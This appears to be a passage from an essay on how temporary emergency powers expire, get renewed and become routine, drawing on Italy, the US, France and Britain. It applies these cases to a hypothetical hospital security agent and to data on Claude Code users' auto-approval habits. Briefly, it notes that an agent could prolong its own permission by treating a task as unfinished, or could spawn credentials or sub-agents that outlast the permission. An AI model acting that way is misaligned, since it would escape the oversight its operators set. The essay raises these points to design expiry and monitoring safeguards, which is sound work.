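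The highest courts of Italy and India both condemned the reissuing of temporary decrees, but only Italy's government stopped. The most likely reason is that a reissued decree could fail sooner in Italy. Ordinary Italian judges were already refusing to apply reissued decrees, and the Constitutional Court could now continue reviewing a rule after it was reissued in a new decree. In the Indian state of Bihar, a challenger had to bring a case and wait, for decades in the schools dispute, while the government kept the benefit of the ordinance. Italy's political leaders had also received several public warnings by October 1996, including a letter from the president, which may partly explain why the government stopped.

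### Renewal by notice in the United States

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. In January 2026, President Trump used one notice in the Federal Register (2026) to continue emergencies from five earlier orders for another year, saying the circumstances still posed "unusual and extraordinary threats". Some of those emergencies were the basis for the drug tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down a month later.

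The oldest US national emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. A president last renewed it in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. It has been due to expire every year, but the president, who holds the emergency powers, also decides whether to let them lapse.

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in each chamber, without the president's signature, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This was a legislative veto, which the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) defines as a power for Congress, or part of it, to block an executive action by voting. In 1983, the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can overrule the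 executive only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congress then rewrote several statutes to comply. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, argues that the changes shifted considerable power to the president, who can now veto a resolution ending an emergency. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. POGO's *Fact Sheet Reforming the National Emergencies Act* notes that Congress voted twice to end the emergency Trump declared in 2019 to fund a border wall, but he vetoed both resolutions.

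The act also provides for a review every six months, when each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on whether an emergency should end, according to the text on GovInfo, the government's publishing service. Both chambers have read this as permission to vote if a member introduces a resolution, not as a duty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*. If nobody introduces one, the review doesn't happen.

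Only four emergencies were in effect when Congress began the reform, and the senators on the committee in charge thought that was far too many. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 50 in early 2026. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number at 48. Presidents have made 91 declarations under the act, so more than half are still in effect. The number somewhat overstates the disruption, since many of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions that Congress broadly supports, but that support is also a reason to ask why they are still treated as emergencies.

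A draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), dated 8 June, would end an emergency unless Congress passed a law approving each renewal. The effect might be modest. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that when senators promoted an earlier bill of this kind, the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most declarations anyway, though presidents might declare fewer or shorter emergencies.

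### A law that lapsed while its powers continued

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed US agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, without a court order for each target. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025. They also collect the messages of Americans who write to those targets, and can search those messages without a warrant. Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it each time it was due to expire until 2026.

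Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to extend it. According to Sledge (2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*), many members wanted a warrant requirement, and Democratic support collapsed when Trump picked a political loyalist as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. On 5 June seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block an extension (CBS News, 2026, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*). On 11 June the House rejected another by 218 votes to 198 (DeCamp, 2026, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*).

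The surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed because the law let any authorization then in force run until its own expiry date. A special court approves the program for up to a year at a time, and had last done so on 17 March 2026. The agencies can therefore continue until March 2027, nine months after Congress let the power lapse, and companies must still hand over data. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the court had upheld a similar provision in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired. Yahoo lost that case, and Congress then strengthened the provision, according to the Brennan Center for Justice.

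Such a provision makes sense because an investigation that stops at midnight may be hard to restart. The government says that over 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). But the provision also means that the real expiry date is either the law's own or that of the last authorization under it, whichever is later. An agency that obtains a one-year authorization the day before the law expires has postponed the deadline by almost a year.

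The deadline gave critics some leverage. In 2024, when Congress last passed a longer extension of Section 702, it wrote the FBI's approval procedures for searching Americans' data into law. These searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The procedures existed before the law required them, so the deadline accounts for only part of the drop.

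In November 2026, supporters of Section 702 were trying to restore it before the new Congress met, possibly through the annual defense bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). More than 25 civil society groups objected that adding it to that bill would avoid a proper debate. If Congress does nothing, intelligence agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target once the authorization runs out.

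### A rising majority

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed in 2004 that each renewal of emergency powers should be harder than the last. Under the plan, meant for the aftermath of terrorist attacks, the president could act alone for a week or two. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority in both chambers of Congress voted to continue it for two months. The next two months would require a 60 percent vote, the two after that 70 percent, and every further extension 80 percent. South Africa's constitution already had a milder version, under which the National Assembly can first extend a state of emergency by a simple majority but needs 60 percent for later extensions.

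Renewal normally gets easier over time, as a power becomes familiar, officials come to depend on it, and each extension gets less attention than the one before. The rising majority is meant to make renewal harder instead. After about six months, a little over a fifth of either chamber could end the emergency, so a president would have to keep persuading opponents as well as allies.

In a chamber of 100 where everyone votes, the rules compare like this:

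| Rule | If the chamber does nothing | Votes needed to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Article 48 | The decree stays in force | 51 to end it |
| National Emergencies Act, as passed | The president can renew | 51 to end it |
| National Emergencies Act, since *Chadha* | The president can renew | 67 to end it over a veto |
| Ordinary sunset clause | The power ends | 51 to keep it |
| Ackerman's plan, after about six months | The power ends | 80 to keep it |

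Several legal scholars attacked the proposal as soon as it appeared. David Cole argued that Ackerman relied too much on legislators and too little on judges, and that the plan would let the government detain people without evidence against them. A majority may be willing to extend an emergency that falls mainly on an unpopular minority. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge objected to any separate constitutional regime for emergencies, because ordinary constitutional arguments might lose their force just when people needed them.

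A high bar also lets a small group end emergency powers while the emergency continues, or demand something unrelated in return for its votes. And it protects nobody if the voters aren't free. Hitler's Enabling Act passed with 82.5 percent of the votes cast, which would have cleared even Ackerman's highest bar.

The Italian and Indian records suggest that if the count of renewals starts again with each new declaration, a president who can't get 70 percent will declare a slightly different emergency and need only 51 percent. Ackerman's plan would therefore need something like judgment 360, with a court willing to decide whether an emergency is really new. The president could also seek the same powers through ordinary law, where the rising majority doesn't apply.

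### Expiry for the hospital's agent

The shortest permission that makes sense lasts for a single task. For example, when the technician declares an attack and lets the agent act on weaker evidence, that extra permission should end when the technician closes the incident. It also needs a fixed end time, such as 8 a.m., in case nobody remembers to close the incident. The agent shouldn't decide when the task is over, because it could extend its own permission by treating the task as unfinished.

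Nothing the agent does under a rule should stay in effect long after the rule expires. If the quarterly permission lapses at midnight, a workstation that the agent disconnected at 11 p.m. may stay disconnected until 8 a.m., but those eight extra hours are harmless. If the agent can create passwords or start other agents that work for a year, however, these can outlast the permission by months, which is the Section 702 problem. The simplest remedy is for separate code to make each password or agent expire no later than the rule.

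The security team shouldn't be the one to renew the permission. The rule spares its members night shifts, so they have a reason to keep it even if it works badly. The hospital's chief nurse would be a better choice, because both wrong disconnections and real attacks would harm the wards. The chief nurse may underrate threats that never reach the wards, so the security team should present its case first.

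A president can renew an emergency by stating that the threat continues. The hospital should ask for numbers:

- how many workstations the agent disconnected, and how many of them were compromised
- how long each machine was off, and what the ward could not do meanwhile
- which intrusions the agent missed

If the agent disconnects nothing for a quarter, there may have been no intruders, or the detector may have missed them. The security team can check by staging a few intrusions and seeing whether the agent responds.

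The rising bar can then consist of evidence instead of votes. Suppose the act-or-ask formula gives the hospital a threshold of 0.5, so that more than half of the disconnections must be right. In its first quarter the agent disconnects 12 machines, of which 8 turn out to be compromised. That looks good enough, but a rule that was right only half the time would do at least as well in about 19 percent of quarters. If the agent keeps up the same record, luck becomes a less plausible explanation:

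| Renewal | Right disconnections so far | Chance of doing this well if only half are right | Highest chance the hospital accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 of 12 | 19% | 20% |
| Second | 16 of 24 | 8% | 10% |
| Third | 24 of 36 | 3% | 5% |
| Fourth | 32 of 48 | 1.5% | 2% |

The bar for renewal rises, but a rule that keeps working passes every time. This avoids the main drawback of Ackerman's version, in which a power can fail for lack of votes even when it is as necessary as ever. A rule that was right in 7 cases out of 12 would fail at the first renewal, because a coin flip would do at least that well 39 percent of the time. The hospital's original detector, which is right about 15 percent of the time, would fail by a wide margin.

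Past evidence loses its value when the hospital changes its network, so the count should start again after a purchase like the new imaging software. The security team could exploit this by presenting a minor update as a new rule whenever the standard for renewal gets too high. To prevent that, the hospital can borrow the Italian test. A permission with the same trigger and the same action counts as a renewal, whatever its title, unless the chief nurse agrees that circumstances have changed.

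Letting the permission lapse must also be safe, or nobody will dare to do it. Letting Italy's decrees lapse was so destructive that everyone had a reason to prevent it. When the hospital's permission lapses, the detector should keep running and the agent should call the technician on duty instead of disconnecting machines itself. This would mean some broken sleep and slower responses, but the hospital would learn how much harm the delay does. If no technician is on duty at night, the hospital needs to arrange one before the expiry date, since otherwise the chief nurse has no real choice about whether to renew.

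Permissions that expire very quickly can make review less careful. If the hospital has 30 such rules for its agents and the chief nurse's office can properly examine ten a month, each rule can come up for renewal every three months. If all of them expired monthly, the office would have 30 renewals a month and would probably start approving them unread, much as the testers in Anthropic's study approved dangerous commands. Rules that can do serious harm could still expire monthly if the harmless ones ran for a year.

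## How exceptional permission becomes routine

Even when a rule passes every renewal, its use can grow beyond what the people who wrote it intended. The hospital's agent might act more often, disconnecting two workstations in its first month and forty in its twelfth. It might act for new purposes, such as disconnecting machines because staff have installed games on them, with no sign of an intruder. Or the hospital might copy the night rule into its standard procedures, so that the agent acts at any hour and nobody has to renew the rule. These changes often happen together, but each can happen without the others.

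How often an emergency power is used gets the most attention because it is easy to count. Germany's Article 48 decrees rose from 5 in 1930 to 60 in 1932. Emergency powers can also become routine without being used more often. During France's state of emergency of 2015–2017, police made most of their emergency searches in the first weeks, but officials found new purposes for the emergency, and parliament later moved several of its powers into ordinary law.

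### Two years of emergency in France

On 13 November 2015, terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. Within hours, the French government declared a state of emergency under a law that parliament had passed in 1955 for the war in Algeria. The law let the interior minister and the prefects, who represent the government locally, order searches of homes without a judge's warrant. The minister could also put people under house arrest, which usually meant confining them to a town or district and making them report to the police up to three times a day.

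A French state of emergency ends after 12 days unless parliament extends it. Parliament extended the one declared in November 2015 six times, until 1 November 2017. Hennette-Vauchez (2018), in *La France sous état d'urgence (14 novembre 2015-1er novembre 2017)*, describes the case for each extension as somewhat circular. The government said the threat persisted, and the Conseil d'État, which advises it on draft laws, agreed, using the government's own information. Members of parliament then relied on the Conseil's opinion.

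Police had made more than 2,000 searches by 30 November 2015, over half of the total up to the following May. Gauvain (2017), in *Rapport sur le projet de loi renforçant la sécurité intérieure*, counts only 161 between late December 2016 and June 2017, fewer than one a day. House arrests also fell, from 268 in force at the end of the first phase to 62 in June 2017. But the Assemblée nationale's *Bilan statistique de l'état d'urgence* (2017) gives their average length as 266 days, and 13 people had been under house arrest for more than a year.

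Two members of parliament, one from the majority and one from the opposition, monitored the emergency from inside the National Assembly. The results of the searches come from their report, Raimbourg and Poisson's *Rapport d'information sur le contrôle parlementaire de l'état d'urgence* (2016):

| Period | Searches | Led to criminal proceedings | Proceedings linked to terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
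| 14 November 2015 – 25 May 2016 | 3,750 | 605 (16%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| 21 July – early December 2016 | 542 | 65 (12%) | 25 (4.6%) |

Of the 61 proceedings linked to terrorism, 20 concerned suspected terrorist conspiracies and 41 concerned speech or online material, such as praise of terrorism.

In the first period, slightly under half of the searches drew on information from the intelligence services. Ordinary local police initiated almost all the others, and some of their orders openly concerned drugs or illegal weapons. Poisson, the opposition member, was reluctant to blame the police. Terrorists do buy weapons from criminals, and nobody can know in advance what a search will find, so a low success rate doesn't show that the searches were unreasonable. It does suggest that many had little to do with the attacks.

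The second period shows that an operator can partly reverse this drift. In July 2016, after an attack in Nice, the interior minister told prefects to aim their measures at terrorism and violent radicalization. The share of searches that led to terrorism proceedings rose more than fourfold. But one search that month concerned a man whom officials suspected of fraud in gold sales and who appeared to have posed on Facebook with a Kalashnikov-style rifle.

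### From terrorism to protests

The 1955 law had one trigger for declaring an emergency and another for using emergency powers. The government could declare an emergency if serious breaches of public order created an imminent danger. The minister could then put people under house arrest if there were serious reasons to think their behavior threatened security and public order, and the law did not require this threat to be the same as the one that justified the emergency.

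Within two weeks, the minister ordered the house arrest of 27 people to prevent disorder at a UN climate conference that Paris was about to host, although officials managed to notify only 12 of them. The Conseil d'État, which is also France's highest administrative court, upheld this reading of the law in December 2015, noting that the police were busy with the terrorist threat and also had to protect the conference.

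In spring 2016, prefects used emergency powers against protests over a labor-law reform. According to Amnesty International's *France* (2017), authorities issued 639 orders between November 2015 and May 2017 to keep particular people away from public assemblies, and 574 of them targeted labor-law protesters. Authorities banned one student from two protests because police had once arrested him at another, without charging him. Some of the protests did turn violent, but the authorities had declared the emergency to deal with a different problem.

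Amnesty International also questioned the argument about police resources. At one peaceful protest in Paris, its observers watched officers surround hundreds of people on a bridge for several hours, an operation that requires many officers.

The authorities used emergency powers again in October 2016, when they cleared a migrant camp in Calais. The prefect closed the area to most outsiders and banned four people on the grounds that they might join violent protests. Raimbourg and Poisson accepted that such uses were legal, but proposed that parliament consider limiting emergency measures to addressing the threat that had led to the declaration.

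The hospital's rule could go wrong in the same way. Once the technician has declared an attack, the agent could apply the lower standard of evidence to any machine that looks odd, including one with an unrelated fault. The rule should lower the standard only for signs of the intrusion the technician has confirmed.

Familiarity also changed how French officials used their emergency powers. In November 2015, none of the officials applying them had experience of them. A year later, Raimbourg and Poisson found that officials had learned to combine these powers with their ordinary ones, which made the state of emergency harder to end. They warned against letting it become a quiet routine. Poisson had voted for the first extension and against the later ones, and he thought a long emergency might become different in kind from a short one.

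### The emergency ends and the powers stay

Two days before the emergency expired, a new law added versions of four emergency powers to France's ordinary internal security code. Officials could set up security zones around places at risk, close places of worship, restrict individuals' movements, and search homes. The law limited these powers to preventing terrorism and required a judge's approval before a search. Gauvain, who presented the bill to the National Assembly, argued that it did not simply copy the emergency into ordinary law. Hennette-Vauchez reports that many observers nevertheless thought France had normalized the emergency more than it had ended it.

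The powers were temporary at first. According to the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la prévention d'actes de terrorisme* (2021), they were due to lapse at the end of 2020, but parliament postponed the date to 31 July 2021. One day before that deadline, *Loi no 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (Journal officiel, 2021) repealed the expiry clause.

A good argument for this kind of transfer is that an ordinary law with a stated purpose and a role for judges is safer than an emergency that officials can use against almost any disorder. France's Constitutional Council also held that restrictions on an individual's movements may not last more than 12 months in total, however serious the threat. But the law looks moderate mainly in comparison with the emergency. It gave officials considerably more power over people whom no court had convicted than they had in early November 2015, before the emergency.

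Officials later began using these powers more often. France's national human-rights commission found that they used them four to five times as much for the 2024 Olympics as in earlier years, according to *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (2026), from the French human rights league (LDH). The Olympics were an obvious target, so a temporary increase may have been justified. Continued high use after the Games would be a clearer sign of drift.

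### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar change of baseline in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals in their joints to keep hot gas from escaping. The design did not allow for any erosion of the seals, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one.

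The shuttle had returned safely, and tests and calculations suggested that a seal could lose more rubber than this and still work, so NASA and the company that built the boosters accepted the damage. When later flights came back with worse damage, engineers judged it against what earlier flights had survived rather than against the original design. In January 1986, on an unusually cold morning, a booster joint failed soon after launch and all seven people on board died.

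Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Each departure from the standard that doesn't end in disaster becomes the baseline for judging the next one. She found that the engineers and managers mostly followed their organization's procedures and did not think they were being reckless, so a search for rule-breakers would have missed the problem.

A run of successes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If every flight had carried a one-in-25 risk of disaster, the first 24 would still have had about a 38 percent chance of all returning safely. Similarly, if the hospital's agent makes 100 disconnections without harming a patient, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 3 percent.

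The eroded seals were a warning, even though the flights succeeded. The hospital needs to record such warnings separately from harm. Suppose the agent disconnects a workstation one minute after a nurse has finished reading a drug chart. A log that records only harm to patients will omit this near miss, and next time the nurse may still be reading when the agent disconnects the workstation.

It can still be right to relax a standard. Doctors did so with defibrillators on the evidence of a randomized trial, while NASA's only evidence was that earlier flights had come back.

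### Standing permissions for coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how often Claude Code users chose full auto-approve, a setting in which the agent doesn't ask for approval of its actions. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions chose it in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 chose it in more than 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about 10 sessions did so in 5 percent of turns, compared with about 9 percent for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

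The longest turns also became longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across Anthropic's model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of the increase. It fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly.

The second set of figures, from August, covers standing permissions. A Claude Code user can write a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking again. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written at least one such rule, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules nearly as broad in practice. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost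 everyone who has written a rule has written a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

These rules can extend a permission to new purposes without anyone deciding to. For example, a user who is tired of approving the same Python test might let the agent run any Python program. A Python program can also delete files or send them to another computer, so the user would also be approving those actions.

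Working without human approval of each action, previously an exception, became the default in August, when Anthropic made its checking program the default. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. As in France, the ordinary version has safeguards that the exception lacked. The checking program reviews actions that would run without review if the user had bypassed the checks, and it ignores the broadest standing rules. But those rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

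### Earned trust or eroded attention

Anthropic interprets the February figures mainly as a sign of growing trust. In its view, experienced users have learned that watching the agent and stepping in when necessary works better than approving every step. People have less reason to check an agent that makes fewer mistakes, and data from Anthropic's own staff give this reading some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

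But users could also be approving more because they have stopped paying attention. Each session that ends without trouble makes the next approval seem less necessary, much as each safe flight made the eroded seals seem more acceptable. The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because users can interrupt for reasons that don't involve looking for dangerous commands. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

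People who approve each action also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse at the prompt. Claude Code users refuse about 3 percent of permission prompts. If a turn contains five prompts and refusals are independent, a user who approves by hand will refuse at least one prompt in about 14 percent of turns, while experienced users interrupt in 9 percent. Users who switch to auto-approval could therefore interrupt more often and still stop the agent less often.

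The February comparison has other limits. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users start with a default that requires approval, so some of the change may only reflect people finding a setting they would have preferred from the start. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting to begin with.

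The August figures suggest eroded attention more than earned trust. A rule that lets the agent run any Python program is too broad to reflect a judgment that a particular task is safe. The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's approval study also became less careful within a single session, which seems too short for the agent to have earned much trust. Still, many users with broad rules may work on projects where mistakes are easy to undo. Anthropic estimated in February that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible.

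Both readings are probably partly right, and deserved trust may itself erode attention. An agent that makes one serious mistake in 1,000 actions has earned some confidence, but its user gets very little practice at spotting mistakes. Better data could show which effect matters more:

| What to measure | If trust is earned | If attention has eroded |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents per 1,000 risky actions, by level of permission | No higher under broad permissions | Higher under broad permissions |
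| Share of planted errors that users catch, by experience | Stays level or rises | Falls |
| Where users loosen their settings | Mostly on work they can undo | On all kinds of work |
| What users do after a serious mistake | Tighten the permission | Leave it as it was |

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions under manual approval and under the checking program provides part of the first measurement. It would be better evidence about trust if it also included sessions in which users bypassed the checks and separated new users from experienced ones. It would also need to compare similar work, since a careful user may bypass the checks only on a computer that contains nothing valuable.

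Planted errors are a more direct test because the right answer is known. An operator could repeat the paid-tester study on real users, comparing those with 10 sessions to those with 750. With about 300 people in each group, the operator would detect a drop in the catch rate from 14 to 7 percent about four times out of five. For people who no longer see prompts, the operator could plant a harmless but obvious error in the agent's work and record whether anyone stops it.

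### Signs an operator can count

An operator doesn't need to settle the question of trust before watching for drift. Suppose that the hospital's agent disconnects 12 workstations without asking in its first quarter and 12 in its fourth, and is right about 8 of them each time. The rule would pass an accuracy test at renewal, but other counts could still have changed:

| What to count | First quarter | Fourth quarter |
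|---|---|---|
| Share of all disconnections that the agent made without asking | 30% | 70% |
| New kinds of use per month | 0 | 2 |
| Days since a technician last refused a request from the agent | 12 | 140 |
| Average time a disconnected machine stays off | 5 hours | 11 hours |
| Times staff have loosened a limit, and times they have tightened one | 0 and 0 | 3 and 0 |

The share of actions taken under the exception is a more useful measure than the raw number, which will rise in any quarter with more attacks. In the table, the number hasn't changed, but the share has risen because people now approve far fewer disconnections themselves. A permission meant for exceptional cases has become the usual way of disconnecting a machine.

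To count new kinds of use, the hospital needs a written list of the purposes it had in mind at the start. If the agent disconnects a visitor's laptop for the first time, someone should record the use as new and decide whether the rule should cover it. The hospital could also measure the share of uses that turn out to serve the original purpose. In the first period of the French searches, 1 percent led to terrorism proceedings, though that measure misses searches that reasonably ruled someone out.

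A long time without a refusal may mean that the agent's requests have improved or that the technician has stopped reading them. If technicians used to refuse 5 percent of requests, they would approve 60 in a row by chance only about 5 percent of the time, so a run that long is worth investigating with a test request.

Most importantly, the hospital should compare each count with the first quarter's count as well as the previous one. A monthly increase of 10 percent may not look alarming, but it more than triples the count in a year. If the hospital has a good reason to change the baseline, such as a new network, it should record the reason and keep the old figures. Otherwise, people will judge each increase against the last one they accepted, as the shuttle engineers did.

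The people who benefit from a permission shouldn't be the only ones counting how often it is used. During the French emergency, a parliamentary committee published figures every week and later every two weeks, and for a time the committee's staff supplied the interior minister's figures. The 2017 law requires the government to report every year on its use of the new powers. But according to an amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale after the 2024 Olympics, the latest report covered 2022, so it did not include the increase in use for the Games.

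## Whether review after the fact constrains anything

Review after the fact can be used to undo an act, punish whoever was responsible, change the rule for next time or inform the public. A review that does one of these well may do none of the others. Members of parliament can still learn from a late report on the French powers of 2017 how often officials restricted people's movements, but the report can't undo those restrictions. At the hospital, a technician who reconnects a nurse's workstation at 2:15 a.m. has undone a mistake without punishing anyone. An auditor who finds the same mistake three months later can only help the hospital change the rule.

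### When the prospect of punishment deters

Suppose an improper act would be worth *G* to the official who is considering it. Let *d* be the chance that a reviewer finds the act, *s* the chance that a finding leads to punishment, and *L* the loss from the punishment. An official who cares only about gain and loss will hold back if

$$d \cdot s \cdot L > G.$$

If reviewers find one improper act in five, and one finding in ten leads to punishment, the penalty must exceed fifty times the gain to deter the act. A court could impose that on someone who padded an expense claim, but it is hard to think of a penalty that large for someone whose gain was another year in power.

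| Chance of being found (*d*) | Chance that a finding is punished (*s*) | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 50 times the gain |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 12.5 times |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 times |

Delay makes deterrence harder. If an official gives a penalty 20 percent less weight for each year of delay, a four-year wait raises the required penalty from 50 to about 122.

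Undoing the act can do much of the work of a penalty, because it takes away the gain. If a reviewer who finds an improper act also removes the whole gain, the official keeps it only when nobody finds the act, and the condition becomes

$$d \cdot s \cdot L > (1-d)\,G.$$

If *d* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.1, the penalty must still exceed forty times the gain, but if *d* rises to 0.9, the penalty need only be slightly larger than the gain. A review that examines nearly everything and reverses what it rejects therefore hardly needs to punish anyone, as long as it happens before the official has benefited.

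Very large penalties also deter people who would have acted properly. If the penalty is fifty times the gain and reviewers wrongly punish more than 2 percent of proper acts, an official with the same gain at stake will avoid proper acts too. In an emergency, this could mean nobody orders an evacuation.

### Three views of law in an emergency

The legal scholar Oren Gross argued in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that officials facing a catastrophe may have to break the law, and that they should openly admit it when they do. The public then decides whether to accept what they did, and can show its acceptance through a statute, a pardon or re-election. If the public refuses, the official may go to prison or pay damages. Gross wants officials to be unsure what the public will decide, so that they break the law only when they think it is worth the personal risk. He also wants the law itself to stay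 the same, because if judges stretch it to cover an emergency, the change may outlast the emergency.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that law does much to constrain presidents. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that courts and legislatures react too late and know too little to control a president in a crisis. They think elections, public opinion and the need to be believed constrain presidents instead.

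In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), David Dyzenhaus argues that officials must be able to justify emergency measures with legal reasons that a judge can test. He is especially critical of what he calls grey holes, where a review exists on paper but leaves officials free to do much as they like. He thinks these can be worse than having no review, because they make unchecked power look lawful. He proposes designing better reviewers, such as tribunals that can see secret evidence.

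The disagreement is partly about which term in the deterrence condition can be made large. Gross would raise the chance of detection, *d*, to 1 by having officials confess, and would leave the penalty, *s*, to the public. That works for a conscientious official, but an official who is abusing an emergency has a strong reason not to confess. Posner and Vermeule expect voters to impose the penalty, which is plausible for a measure that affects most voters but much less plausible for a measure that is secret or aimed at an unpopular minority. Dyzenhaus's tribunals could find abuses that voters never hear about, but they can constrain the executive only if it shows them the evidence and obeys their rulings.

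Johnson (2020), in *Executives in Crisis*, compares countries whose constitutions contain emergency clauses with the United States, whose constitution has none, and concludes that leaders have found it harder to use the American arrangement to hold on to power. The comparison is weak evidence, since Johnson chose Weimar Germany, de Gaulle's France and Indira Gandhi's India partly because emergency powers had led to at least temporary dictatorship there. Johnson also concedes that the American system relies on respect for informal limits, which is close to Posner and Vermeule's view.

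### Lincoln asks Congress to ratify

Abraham Lincoln's measures at the start of the American Civil War are the usual test of Gross's proposal. Fort Sumter surrendered to Confederate forces in April 1861, while Congress was out of session. Lincoln called up 75,000 militia and summoned Congress to meet on 4 July, eleven weeks later. In the meantime he blockaded southern ports, enlarged the army and navy, and spent money without an appropriation. He also let commanders suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court examine the detention.

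When Congress met, Lincoln told it what he had done and said he had taken some of the military measures, "whether strictly legal or not", in the belief that Congress would ratify them. On 6 August Congress approved his orders concerning the army, the navy, the militia and the volunteers as if it had authorized them beforehand. The approval was a clause in a bill that raised soldiers' pay, so members who opposed the approval had to vote against the pay rise as well.

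Congress could hardly have refused to ratify. The Union had lost the first major battle of the war two weeks earlier, close to Washington, and disbanding the new regiments would have left the capital exposed. Ratification is a real decision only if those asked can refuse without serious harm, and an act usually becomes harder to reverse the longer it has been in effect.

Congress did not approve everything Lincoln had done, however. The August clause left out habeas corpus, and members who wanted to approve the suspension explicitly could not pass a resolution. Lincoln also fits Gross's model less well here because he argued that the suspension was legal. In May, Chief Justice Roger Taney had ruled in the case of a Maryland man held by the army that only Congress could suspend the right, and Lincoln did not comply. In March 1863 Congress authorized suspensions and gave officers who had followed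 the president's orders a defence against lawsuits.

The response to Lincoln's wartime actions provides little evidence about whether ratification deters abuse, though Posner and Vermeule can cite Taney's ruling as an example of a court failing to restrain a president at war, and Gross can cite the voters who re-elected Lincoln in 1864. Most of the people judging Lincoln agreed with his purpose, and a president with a worse purpose and an equally frightened Congress might have received the same approval.

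### Urgent surveillance warrants in Britain

In Britain, a minister who issues a warrant to intercept someone's messages normally needs the approval of a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge. In an urgent case the warrant can take effect first, but the *Investigatory Powers Act* (2016) requires a commissioner to decide whether to approve every such warrant by the end of the third working day after issue. For a warrant issued on a Friday, the deadline is normally the following Wednesday.

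If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and nobody may renew it. The agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can, and the commissioner may order it to destroy what it has collected or limit how it uses the material. But whatever the agency did before the refusal stays lawful under the act. That protects an officer who relied on a warrant in good faith. It also means that a refusal carries no penalty, so this review constrains the agency almost entirely by ending the activity and controlling what happens to the material.

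The table combines figures from two reports by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2022* and the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). "Equipment interference" mostly means hacking into phones and computers.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Interception warrants | 4,574 | 3,058 |
| Urgent interception warrants | 70 (1.5%) | 264 (8.6%) |
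| Equipment interference warrants | 5,323 | 3,028 |
| Urgent equipment interference warrants | 351 (6.6%) | 565 (18.7%) |
| Refusals of either kind, urgent or not | 4 | 9 |

The nine refusals in 2024 include ordinary warrants as well as any urgent ones, so commissioners refused at most about 1.1 percent of urgent cases.

A refusal rate that low could mean that ministers issue urgent warrants only for good reasons, or that commissioners approve nearly anything. Some evidence suggests that commissioners read the applications. In 2024 they asked for more information in 93 cases across all the powers they oversee, and they approved most of those applications only after the applicant explained or revised them. In 2022 their questions led applicants to withdraw seven applications. These figures make a grey hole less likely, but they don't rule it out. A better test would be to mix some applications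 known to be bad in with the real ones and count how many the commissioners stop.

The three-day review has not made urgent warrants steadily rarer. An earlier oversight body, the Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016), reported about 80 urgent interception warrants in a year, and ministers approved 341 in 2017, before the review began. The number fell to 70 in 2022 and then almost quadrupled in two years. The rise is a reason to examine what now counts as urgent, though it doesn't prove abuse, because the mix of threats may have changed.

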